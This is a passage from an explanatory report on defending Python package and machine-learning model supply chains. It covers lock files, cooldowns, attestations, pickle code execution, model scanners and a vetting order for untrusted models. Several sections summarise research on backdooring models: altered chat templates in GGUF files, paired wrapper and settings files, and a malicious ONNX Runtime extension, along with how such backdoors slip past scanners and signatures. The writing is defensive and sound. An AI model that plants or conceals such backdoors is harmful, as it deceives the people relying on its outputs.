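The team can also check how many people can publish a release of the package and how its maintainers handle reports of flaws. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) mentions two warning signs from earlier research on npm: an installation script, and a maintainer whose e-mail domain has expired, since a stranger could register the domain and perhaps take over the account.

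These checks would not have helped with LiteLLM in March 2026, because the attackers published under the project's real name. They also failed with XZ Utils, a compression tool. In 2024 a contributor who had spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust planted a backdoor in it. A reviewer who looked up the contributor would have found a record of helpful work.

The number of releases is another obstacle. Mehedi and colleagues counted 1,284 LiteLLM releases in less than three years, more than one a day, and few users could review them all.

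Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora do some of this checking. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, explains that a new version of a library reaches their users only after a distribution maintainer has reviewed it and put it through a build system. On PyPI and npm, a release becomes available worldwide within seconds. A distribution's review can still miss malicious code, as it did when the XZ backdoor got into the test versions of several distributions.

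### Comparing the published file with its source

Because the code on GitHub can differ from the file that pip installs, the team can download the package from PyPI, unpack it and compare it with the source code for the same version. This takes a few minutes for a package written entirely in Python, and it reveals code added by attackers who gained access to the publishing credential or the build system but didn't change the source.

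A comparison would have shown the extra startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8. In the Ultralytics attack, developers did notice a mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues describe how users reported a "PyPI discrepancy" on GitHub and investigated it together in a thread that grew to over 150 interactions.

A team can compare a package with its source code, but legitimate packages also differ from their source because build tools add and generate files. An attacker can hide malicious code among these differences. In XZ Utils, for example, the release archive contained a malicious script that was absent from the public source code. Compiled packages are harder to check, because the team would have to build the package itself and get an identical file. The comparison can't reveal malicious code that is also in the source. Signatures and build records can replace some of this manual work.

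### Pinning the exact file

The team now has a file it is willing to use and needs every computer to install that same file. Pinning does this with a lock file, whose hashes are short fingerprints calculated from the contents of each package file. Changing even one character of a file produces a different hash. An entry for the engineer's package for reading attachments might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

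```
example-mail-reader==2.4.1 \
    --hash=sha256:9f2c...e41b
example-text-decoder==1.0.3 \
    --hash=sha256:07da...5c90
    # via example-mail-reader
```

When pip installs from a list of packages with hashes, it calculates the hash of each file it downloads and stops if the hash doesn't match the list. Transitive dependencies need hashes as much as the packages that require them. Lock files get long quickly. When Willison tried pip's experimental lock command on two packages, it wrote a file of 519 lines.

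Many projects use the output of another command, pip freeze, which lists only names and versions. PyPI warns that this is not a lock file. The server selects which file to send for a given version. One version often has several files for different operating systems, and someone with a stolen credential may be able to add another. A different server can also offer its own file under the same name and version. The installer would accept any of these files from a version list, but if the list had hashes, it would reject any file whose hash wasn't listed. A lock file with hashes, made before the attack, would have blocked the false torchtriton package that PyTorch users received in 2022.

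A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. If the newest version is malicious when the team creates its lock file, every machine that installs from the lock file will get the malware. Pinned software also receives no security fixes until someone updates the lock file.

The tools in a build pipeline need pinning too, as LiteLLM's unpinned copy of the Trivy scanner showed. PyPI recommends that maintainers identify each outside step in a GitHub workflow by the hash of its code, because a project can later move a version tag to different code.

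### Keeping approved copies on an internal mirror

Larger organisations often run an internal mirror, a server that stores copies of outside packages, and set every installer to use it instead of PyPI. With an allowlist, the mirror offers only packages that someone has approved. An engineer who mistypes a name then gets an error instead of an attacker's package. The mirror also keeps working if PyPI is unavailable or a maintainer deletes a release.

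For an internal mirror of approved packages to work, the organisation has to block direct connections to PyPI, or people in a hurry will bypass the mirror. It also has to approve specific versions, because if LiteLLM is approved only by name and the mirror copies new releases automatically, it will copy a malicious release too. A mirror that searches both private and public packages for the same name can recreate the dependency confusion that affected PyTorch.

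Approving every version by hand takes a lot of staff time, so some companies buy automated screening. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* describes a "repository firewall" that holds suspicious releases, blocks malicious ones and lets the others through once they appear safe. Sonatype sells this kind of product. The firewall's value depends on how accurately the vendor can tell good releases from bad ones, which detectors in general still have trouble doing.

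### Waiting before accepting a new version

To apply a dependency cooldown, the installer checks when PyPI received each file and removes recent files from its list of candidates before choosing the newest of the rest. PyPI gives the following settings for a three-day cooldown, for pip and for uv, another popular installer:

```
# pyproject.toml, for uv
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"

# pip.conf, for pip 26.1 or later
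[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

"P3D" is a standard way to write a period of three days. Both tools also accept a fixed date, which selects the same versions whenever anyone repeats the installation. With a three-day period, the cutoff date moves forward each day, so a later installation can select newer versions.

Cooldowns work because most malicious releases don't stay available for long. Nesbitt cites the engineer William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which gave attackers less than a week. Ten cases are a small sample, but the March 2026 attacks fit the pattern. PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours and those of Telnyx, a telephone package, after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

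Some attacks outlast a cooldown. The blog Arrange Act Assert points out that an attacker who plants malicious code and waits a week can beat a three-day cooldown. The XZ backdoor went undetected for about five weeks, until an engineer investigating slow logins found it. Woodruff himself says cooldowns "won't stop all attackers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Datadog notes that cooldowns also don't help against accidental vulnerabilities, because these can remain in a package for years.

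Developers can also easily bypass a cooldown by accident. Paterson notes in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that one personal installation of LiteLLM outside the project's settings would have been enough to infect a developer. PyPI therefore recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine. A small mistake in the settings can also disable the cooldown. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had no delay because it had written "default: 4" where the tool expected "default-days: 4".

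That project used Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates automatically. Services like this can bring a malicious release into a project within hours. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which 56.2% of Dependabot schedules checked for updates daily and other automated tools accepted about 8% of the proposed updates.

Dependabot has offered cooldowns since July 2025. A study that started from the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub found 1,462 active ones with valid Dependabot settings. Of these, 135, or 9%, had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026, and none had dropped it completely. The most common delay was seven days. Warnings from automated checking tools prompted many of the adoptions, which suggests that a good default may work better than advice. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot has since made a three-day cooldown the default, so the 9% comes from a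 time when projects had to choose it.

Security updates skip Dependabot's cooldown, because delaying a fix leaves a known flaw open. A team that sets its own cooldown in pip or uv needs a similar exception. It can make one for a single installation by setting the period to zero days and naming the exact version it wants.

### What if everyone waits?

Critics argue that a cooldown only works while other people don't use one. Paterson accepts that users mostly detect attacks within a few days, but says that those who wait depend on others to install the malicious version first and get hacked. If everyone waited three days, the first victims would appear on the fourth. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) was sceptical from the start and agreed with supporters only that cooldowns are easy.

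Supporters reply that much of the inspection doesn't require victims. Security companies and researchers download new releases as they appear and examine them on dedicated machines. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a trusted group, and such reports triggered the automatic block on the malicious Telnyx versions. Researchers also detected the Tensorlake compromise within about 11 minutes. This work would continue even if every company waited, and maintainers could still notice a release they hadn't made.

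LiteLLM is better evidence for the critics. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, and the FutureSearch engineer looked into the package because it had crashed his laptop. The XZ backdoor was also discovered because someone was running the new version. A scanner might have found either release if nobody had installed it, but the detector results above give little reason to count on that. A cooldown that everyone used would probably still stop many attacks, though fewer than the record so far suggests. The difference depends on the share of attacks that only victims discover, which nobody seems to have measured.

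Paterson's alternative is an upload queue. The registry would hold each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examined it, and would notify the project's maintainers that a release was waiting. This would protect people who had never heard of cooldowns, and an attacker with a stolen credential could no longer publish a release without the real maintainers being notified. Debian already makes packages wait, usually for 2 to 10 days, before they enter its testing version. A small Ruby package server, gem.coop, offers an optional 48-hour delay.

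A queue would need exceptions for urgent security fixes, and someone would have to decide which releases qualified. Debian has a security team for this, but its collection is far smaller than PyPI's. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review of their own releases and using the money to pay the staff.

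## What do signatures and build records prove?

A valid signature shows who or what produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026, for example, had valid signatures from the project's own pipeline. Signatures and build records still stop several common attacks.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash reveals any change to a file, but only to someone who got the correct hash from a source the attacker can't alter. An attacker who replaces a download on a website can usually replace the hash listed beside it too.

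A digital signature avoids this problem by using two mathematically linked keys. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters the file can't make a valid signature for it without the private key.

PyPI used to accept signatures in an older format called PGP. Publishers could lose their keys or let them leak, and nobody could verify many of the signatures (PyPI, 2024).

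A plain signature also doesn't show how the publisher made the file. A provenance record adds this information. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it can include the build system's identity, the instructions and settings the system used, and the hashes of the dependencies. A signed statement of this kind about a file is called an attestation.

### One package from commit to installation

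Suppose the insurance engineer releases version 2.4.1 of her package for reading e-mail attachments. She commits her last change to GitHub, and the commit gets an identifier calculated from the exact state of the source code. GitHub then runs her release workflow on a hosted machine, and the workflow builds the wheel and calculates its hash.

GitHub gives the workflow an identity token, a signed statement of which workflow is running and from which repository. The engineer has already configured PyPI to accept releases from that workflow, so PyPI checks the identity token and returns a publishing token that soon expires. The workflow therefore needs no stored PyPI token. PyPI introduced this system, called Trusted Publishing, in 2023. The registries for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby have since adopted it, according to EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026).

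The identity token contains the facts a user would want to check, but PyPI can't share the token itself, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains. The workflow therefore makes a separate attestation and signs it through Sigstore, a public signing service. In the procedure outlined in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the workflow proves its identity to Fulcio, a Sigstore component, which issues a short-lived certificate. The workflow then signs the attestation, and the signature goes into Rekor, a public log.

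This is called keyless signing because the engineer has no permanent key to store or lose. LiteLLM signed its container images with a stored key until November 2026, when it switched to keyless signing.

In simplified form, and with invented values, the engineer's attestation would contain:

```
file:        example_mail_reader-2.4.1-py3-none-any.whl
sha256:      9f2c...e41b
repository:  github.com/example/mail-reader
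workflow:    release.yml
commit:      4b81...07ce
```

PyPI verifies the attestation during the upload and rejects it if the signature is invalid. A colleague who wants to install the package can then download the wheel, calculate its hash, fetch the attestation from PyPI, and check the signature and the log entry.

Anyone verifying an attestation also has to compare the repository and workflow it names with the ones they expected. An attacker can build a malicious package in his own repository and get a valid attestation for it. The malicious torchtriton package of 2022 could have had one, but it would still have failed a check that required PyTorch's own repository as the source.

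### Which attacks these records stop

Trusted Publishing removes the permanent token that an attacker could steal and use later. LiteLLM adopted it only after the March 2026 attack. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* claims the method "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That claim is fair for stored tokens, but a short-lived token did not protect TanStack, because the attackers were already inside its pipeline. Projects also have to revoke their old tokens when they switch, which Ultralytics had not done.

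Attestations help users notice a release that did not come from the usual workflow. If LiteLLM had normally published attestations, their absence from the two malicious versions of March 2026 would have looked suspicious.

Attestations are also useful after an attack. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they let responders trace what had happened at Ultralytics. Attestations could not have blocked the first malicious versions, because those came from the project's own pipeline.

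### How far can users trust the build system?

SLSA is an industry specification that grades how well a build system protects its releases and records. The table follows the levels in SLSA's Build track, with an example for each of the top two.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the developer built the package | Mistakes | |
| Build L2 | A hosted build system that signs the record | Tampering after the build | Uploading a malicious file with a stolen token, as at LiteLLM in March 2026 |
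| Build L3 | A hardened build system that isolates each build | Tampering during the build | Poisoning a shared cache, as at TanStack |

Sources disagree about which of these levels the attestations in the TanStack attack met. VentureBeat reported that every malicious version had a valid Build L3 attestation, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites the security company StepSecurity for the same claim. But the specification maintainers' account of the attack, SLSA (2026), puts npm's built-in attestations at Build L2, which doesn't require isolation between builds.

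Build L3 requires that no build can put false entries into another build's cache, reach the system's signing secrets, or alter the environment of a later build. The TanStack attackers did all of these things. The standard's maintainers have an interest in defending it, but the specification explicitly treats cache poisoning as a threat that Build L3 must prevent. On GitHub, developers can currently reach that level by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

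The TanStack attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who checked them carefully would have found nothing wrong. However, both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test detected a problem while the stolen token was already in use. The usual verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but an alert for releases from failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. By contrast, when LiteLLM's own pipeline signed a malicious release in October 2026, the container image's build record listed the wrong source repository, with a name one hyphen away from the real one, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

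A build packages whatever source code it receives, even when it is perfectly isolated. A maintainer who plants a backdoor in the source will get an accurate Build L3 record for the result. Version 1.2 of the specification therefore adds a Source Track, which records who made a change and whether it went through the required review. This makes a single stolen account less useful to an attacker, but a reviewer can still approve harmful code without recognising it.

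A package's level also does not cover its dependencies. The engineer's package could reach Build L3 and still install a library with no build record. Few organisations could check the records for every dependency themselves, so the specification allows a trusted verifier to check them and publish one signed summary.

Independent rebuilding gives stronger evidence about the build itself. Someone else builds the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the original file. A poisoned cache in the original pipeline would not affect the second build, so the files would differ. This works only if untampered builds produce identical files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which over 96% of the packages in one Debian release met that condition.

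### Signing a model

In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue that models need the same protections as software packages. Nguyen and colleagues summarise their proposal as signing models and attesting to their provenance. The comparison works well for delivery, because a user who downloads a model from a public site has the same reason as a PyPI user to ask whether the file came from its supposed developer.

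The Open Source Security Foundation's model signing specification lets users check whether a model's files have changed since the publisher signed them. A model usually comes as a folder of files, so the publisher's tool calculates a hash for each file and signs the list, using either a stored key or Sigstore's keyless method. If someone later replaces the weights on a download site or an internal server, the new file's hash won't match the signed one.

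NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Checking the signature when a server downloads the model is still a manual step. An add-on for Kubernetes can check it automatically before the model starts, but only for jobs the administrator has labelled.

A signature protects only the files on the signed list. Many publishers sign the weights but leave out the templates and wrapper code that prepare the model's input. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) alters these unsigned files, so the weights still pass verification. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper describes this practice as rare on open model sites.

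The developer's signature also stops matching when the insurance company trains its downloaded model on customer e-mails, because training changes the weights. The company can sign the new model, but that signature doesn't prove which model the company started from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some services combine a base model with separately made adapters (small sets of extra weights) at run time. One signature made in advance can't cover every combination.

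### Can anyone rebuild the model?

Many people who run a language model on their own computer use a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the model's developer usually makes this copy and can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor during the conversion. To rule this out, a user would have to repeat the conversion from the signed original and get an identical file.

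Liu and Tsai measured how often published information allows this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and excluded two that had no weight file. For each of the other 198, they examined the description page and the start of one model file.

None of the 198 GGUF files recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, so none met the researchers' conditions for independent rebuilding. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the files, so often only technical settings were missing.

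A small trial supports that reading. The researchers could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format using only the published details of four repositories. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight test files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. Another compiler choice made the results identical across all the machines they tested and worsened the model's text prediction score by only 0.06%. Publishers could therefore make this step verifiable with little loss of quality, at least with recent software.

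Rebuilding the quantized copy still proves nothing about the original weights. If they contain a backdoor, a correct conversion can carry it into the new file. Checking the original would mean repeating the training with the same data, code and settings, and few outsiders could afford that for a large model. An exact match also seems unlikely after weeks of training on thousands of processors, since one compiler setting can change the result of even a simple conversion.

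Without a training record, users have only the developer's word for which data and process produced the model. A signed record with the hashes of the data and code would let them check later whether the model was trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. But it would not show that the data was sound. If someone at the insurance company edited the training data before training began so that one type of complaint was never marked urgent, the record would contain the correct hash of the altered file, and the signature on the finished model would be valid.

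### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials extends a list of software components to include models and datasets. The CycloneDX format has a version for machine learning, called ML-BOM. One contributor has submitted a separate draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, for recording hashes of the original weights, the quantized copy and the conversion tool. The draft has no official status. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires the publisher to tie a quantized model to the calibration data used to produce it, although that data affects the result.

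As with software, a company can search such a list once a problem becomes public, but the list is only as reliable as the person or tool that wrote it. The SLSA documentation compares a bill of materials to the ingredients on a food label, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. A build system can automatically supply much of that evidence for a packaged library, but someone has to record a model's data and settings during training, because nobody can reliably work them out from the finished weights.

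### How many packages and models have signatures?

In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation, according to PyPI (2025). More than 50,000 projects were using Trusted Publishing, and over 20% of the year's files were uploaded through it. The monthly share had passed 25% by October, according to a separate post by PyPI (2025). One reason for the growth is that projects using Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub tool get attestations by default, as Sigstore explains. The percentages count uploads, so a project that releases daily affects them far more than one that releases once a year. They don't show what share of projects, or of the packages people install, have attestations.

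Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, but nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for how many are signed. There also seems to be no reliable figure for how many users verify signatures on packages or models.

PyPI rejects broken attestations at upload without any effort from users, but it doesn't require attestations, so an attacker with a stolen token can upload a file without one. A company that refused all files without attestations would have rejected about five in six of those uploaded in 2025. It could more realistically require attestations from projects that already publish them, and investigate when one of their new releases lacks an attestation.

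## Why can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

Some model formats store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights, and the program that opens the file runs those instructions. The most common of these formats is pickle, which comes with Python. An attacker can add instructions that run with all the permissions of whoever opens the file, and signing the file doesn't prevent this.

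### A file that is also a program

In memory, a trained model is a set of linked objects, such as layers, weights and category names. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes, a process called serialization. Loading the file rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

Rebuilding some Python objects requires running code. An object that holds weights, for example, may need a function that reads them from a second file. Pickle handles this by writing a short program into the file. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), Python's loader runs the program's instructions in order. Some instructions create simple values, such as numbers. Others import a Python function by name, or call it with arguments from the file. The loader keeps the results on a stack, and whatever is on top at the end is the loaded model.

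A Python class can choose which function the file will call through a special method named `__reduce__`. This harmless example uses it to print a greeting:

```
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello from the file",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())   # save
pickle.loads(data)                # load
```

When the program saves the object, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the text into `data`, but not the `Greeting` class. When the program loads `data`, the loader imports `print`, puts the text on the stack, and calls `print` with it. The greeting appears on the screen, although the program only loaded data. The loaded object is `None`, because that is what `print` returns.

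Genuine pickle model files call Python functions to assemble their weights. An attacker can add a call that runs a system command, and if the rest of the file is intact, the model will still load and work. Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of victims' computers. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources, and security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

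### How common are unsafe and malicious files?

Pickle remains common despite these warnings. Kellas and colleagues counted file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. About 21% offered no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

People downloaded the pickle-only repositories over 400 million times a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors, a safer format, had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but the count doesn't show which file those users loaded. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights as safetensors, but some people who adapted these models published their versions with an extra pickle file of training settings.

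Only a small share of these files are malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) says that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported problems in 51,700 models. That is nearly 4%, but the company's scanner also flags some harmless files that use risky features.

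The same research group later ran 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face, watched what they did, and found 23 malicious ones, or about one in 3,400 (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*). The files came from repositories updated in 2025, excluding files over 16 GiB and those that needed extra software, and the researchers observed only the loading stage. They checked the flagged files by hand, so the 23 are reliable, but nobody knows how many malicious files they missed.

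### What can each format carry?

Every format can carry weights with a backdoor. The table lists the other risks.

| Format or loader | What it loads | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Almost any Python object | Any code, run during loading |
| PyTorch's restricted loader (`weights_only=True`) | Weights and a few approved types, from a pickle file | Harmful model code from another source |
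| Safetensors | Weights | Harmful model code from another source |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and a prompt template | An altered template |
| Keras (`.keras`) | Weights and a description of the layers in JSON, a text format | Python code in custom layers if safe mode is off; flaws in the loader |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Operations that read files or use the network |
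| ONNX | Weights and a graph built from a limited set of operations | Misuse of permitted operations or of added ones |

PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, still reads pickle but lets the file call only functions on a short list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would not load. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to judge for themselves which are safe.

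Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, did this because flair's models call functions outside the allowed list. A developer who follows flair's instructions therefore gets unrestricted loading without asking for it.

Safetensors avoids the problem by storing only weights, and it has passed independent security audits. The user still needs code that defines the model's layers, but that code usually comes from an established library.

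ONNX includes the model's structure but limits it to predefined mathematical operations, which makes it a good choice for running a finished model. It is less suitable for further training, and developers can't convert every model to it. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse some operations in ONNX and SavedModel in particular settings, though the researchers knew of no real attacks.

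### Flaws in loaders that promise safety

Loading a model from JSON can also be dangerous, even though JSON contains only text and seems safer than pickle. The text can name Python functions for the loader to find and use, and a loader that checks those names carelessly may run a harmful one.

Digregorio and colleagues (2025) examined the code of Keras and of Skops, a library for sharing models made with the scikit-learn toolkit. Both libraries describe models in JSON and offer loading methods that their developers present as safer. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each library, that let whoever made a model file use it to run any code they wanted.

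Developers have fixed all six, and Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 include the fixes. Researchers have since reported more flaws in Keras, so users need the current version, but many don't have it. After Keras released an important security fix in version 3.9, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer releases.

One of the flaws involved Keras's safe mode, a setting that blocks Python code in custom layers. For an older file format, Keras accepted the setting but didn't apply it, and gave no warning. Google's security team at first declined to fix this, saying it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," the team told the researchers. Keras's developers then fixed the flaw.

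The name of a setting may also make people overconfident. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, without telling them the study was about security. They showed them short loading scripts and asked how comfortable they would be running each one, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rose from 4.5 with Keras's safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0, although it restricts files more tightly. The survey was small and some participants were recruited through social media, so it may not represent developers in general.

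### How well do model scanners work?

Hugging Face shows users the results of several scanners. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded six files that exploited the flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one scan never finished. None of the scanners supported the format of the two "Safe" files, so that label only meant that no scanner had found a problem. Hugging Face also labelled two harmless files with custom layers "Unsafe".

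Most of these scanners look for known signs of an attack, so they can miss new attacks, as package scanners with fixed rules do. Two other approaches block or report anything a harmless model doesn't need to do.

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, applies this to pickle files. It reads the source code of the library that made a model and works out which functions a genuine model of that type would call. It then replaces Python's normal loader with one that allows only those functions. Creating the list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and models took an average of under 3% longer to load.

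The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both blocked every malicious file, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), while PyTorch's loader loaded only 157 (62.3%). Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models, mostly because the files used inconsistent names for the same functions. A company that doesn't use YOLO might therefore have far fewer problems. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

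An attacker might still do harm by combining functions that PickleBall allows. The researchers hadn't seen such an attack and left the question open.

The 2026 tool, RE-MOAT, doesn't depend on the file format. It runs the model and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to a server. It then compares these requests with a list of those expected from the model's framework at each stage, because loading a model and using it require different requests. For example, a model that contacts a server while loading from a local disk would raise an alert.

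The researchers built the lists from 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Together, the lists needed only 27 different entries, which supports their claim that harmless models behave predictably. In their tests, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including some that acted only when the model was in use. PickleBall would have missed those because it works only during loading.

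The researchers then compared six tools on a slightly revised version of PickleBall's dataset. They scored the results twice, once with labels close to the originals and once after changing the labels of 21 files from malicious to harmless. The table shows four of the tools.

| Tool | Malicious files missed, earlier labels (of 80) | Malicious files missed, new labels (of 59) | Harmless files blocked or flagged, earlier labels (of 254) | Harmless files blocked or flagged, new labels (of 275) |
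|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, a scanner used by Hugging Face | 7 | 5 | 16 | 35 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 0 | 96 | 117 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 0 | 52 | 73 |
| RE-MOAT | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score therefore depends on its developers' definition of malicious. Most of the 21 files only printed a message, probably as a test, so calling them harmless is reasonable. But the new labels also count it as an error when PickleBall or the restricted loader refuses those files, although a user loses nothing when a loader rejects a model that exists only to print a message. The earlier labels give a fairer idea of how many useful models each tool would block.

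RE-MOAT also has to run the file to check it, so a team should use it only on an isolated machine. As in a package sandbox, malware could do nothing harmful until the test is over. The researchers knew of no model files that do this, and their tool has no defence against it.

### What a safe file format leaves open

A safetensors file can't run code while it loads, but a model needs more than its weights. If its design is new, the publisher may supply Python code that defines the layers. PyTorch Hub, a service for sharing models, downloads such code from GitHub and runs it without scanning it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs it only if the user allows this through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. This code can do anything a package can, so a team should check it the same way.

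Language models also use a chat template, which arranges the user's messages into the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that a GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, and that programs load the template automatically. Anyone can change the template with ordinary file-editing tools, without retraining the model. If the insurance company used a language model to sort e-mails, an attacker could add an instruction to the template to treat complaints about a certain repair firm as not urgent, while leaving the original developer's weights unchanged.

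Wrapper code creates a similar risk, because it can also change the model's output. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested a wrapper that changed the output only when it was paired with a matching settings file. Someone inspecting either file alone would have had trouble seeing what the pair did. The researchers tried harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the model's answers, on fifteen models.

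The main test used five of the models, and the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs. With defences in place, it appeared in 68% to 82%. One defence was signing the weights but not the wrapper. That shouldn't affect the wrapper, so part of the drop probably came from how the test processed the outputs.

Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have revealed the change. Accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The attack still requires the victim to run the attacker's wrapper, which is a program and could do far more harm than adding a banner.

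An attacker can also target the runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations. Runtimes such as ONNX Runtime accept extensions from other developers, mainly to support different kinds of processor. These extensions work directly on the model's numbers for speed. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension to show what such an extension could do during training.

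With their extension, poisoning a single image produced a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three datasets. Without it, poisoning 0.5% of the images in one dataset produced a backdoor that worked at most about 10% of the time. The extension could also hide the victim's training settings in the finished model for an accomplice to recover later.

Five malware scanners found nothing wrong with the extension, and a valid signature would only have shown which package the victim installed. The extension changed numbers inside the training process without opening network connections, so a monitor like RE-MOAT would probably have missed it. The attack works only if the victim installs the extension, so careful package vetting is the main defence. How much an extension can access depends on the runtime. The researchers had the most access in ONNX Runtime's training mode and less in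 PyTorch and TensorRT.

Even if all the surrounding software is sound, the weights may contain a backdoor that no file scanner can find. A backdoored model and a clean one both look like millions of ordinary numbers, and the harmful behaviour comes from how those numbers combine when the trigger appears, not from any single number. PickleBall and RE-MOAT explicitly exclude such attacks from their scope. A model that mislabels an e-mail opens no files and contacts no servers, so neither tool has anything to block.

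Other tools look for backdoors by testing how a model behaves or by searching its training data for suspicious examples. These tools can catch some attacks, but the models that Rahaman and colleagues compromised passed several of these checks. Ordinary testing will find a backdoor only if someone happens to use the trigger.

### A decision order for an untrusted model

If the insurance company wants a model from a publisher it doesn't know, its engineers could work through these steps:

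1. **Look for the original developer's safetensors version.** Download only that file and the settings it needs, because many repositories keep an old pickle file beside it. Check the signature if there is one.
2. **If only a pickle file exists, use PyTorch's restricted loader in a current version.** If it refuses the file, choose another model or try PickleBall. Don't turn the restriction off on a machine that holds credentials or customer data.
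3. **If the model is still worth the trouble, convert it on a disposable machine.** Use a machine without credentials or network access, load the pickle file there, save the weights as safetensors, and copy out only the new file. This removes any code in the pickle file but leaves a backdoor in the weights.
4. **For Keras and ONNX files, update the software and refuse custom layers or operations the model doesn't need.** Use Keras's safe mode, but keep the machine isolated as if it were off.
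5. **Refuse code from the model's repository unless the model can't run without it.** If it is necessary, review it like any other package and pin the exact version.
6. **Read the chat template, wrapper and settings files together.** Compare them with the original developer's copies, and record a hash of every file in the approved set.
7. **Run the complete system in isolation with invented e-mails.** Watch for network connections, new programs and unexpected file access. A scanner warning is a reason to stop and investigate, but a "Safe" label is no reason to skip this test.
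8. **Limit the harm a backdoor could do.** The sorter needs no access to payments or to other customers' files, and staff can regularly read a random sample of the messages it marks as not urgent. If nobody can check the model's decisions and a wrong one would be serious, choose a model from a developer the company has better reason to trust.

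## Who can change training code, data and releases?

Anyone with write access to a training pipeline can change what the model learns, and anyone with write access to a release pipeline can change what users install. Besides the few engineers whom teams usually intend to have this access, the group includes the machines' administrators, every automated account with write permission, and anyone who has stolen a credential from any of them.

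### What write access allows

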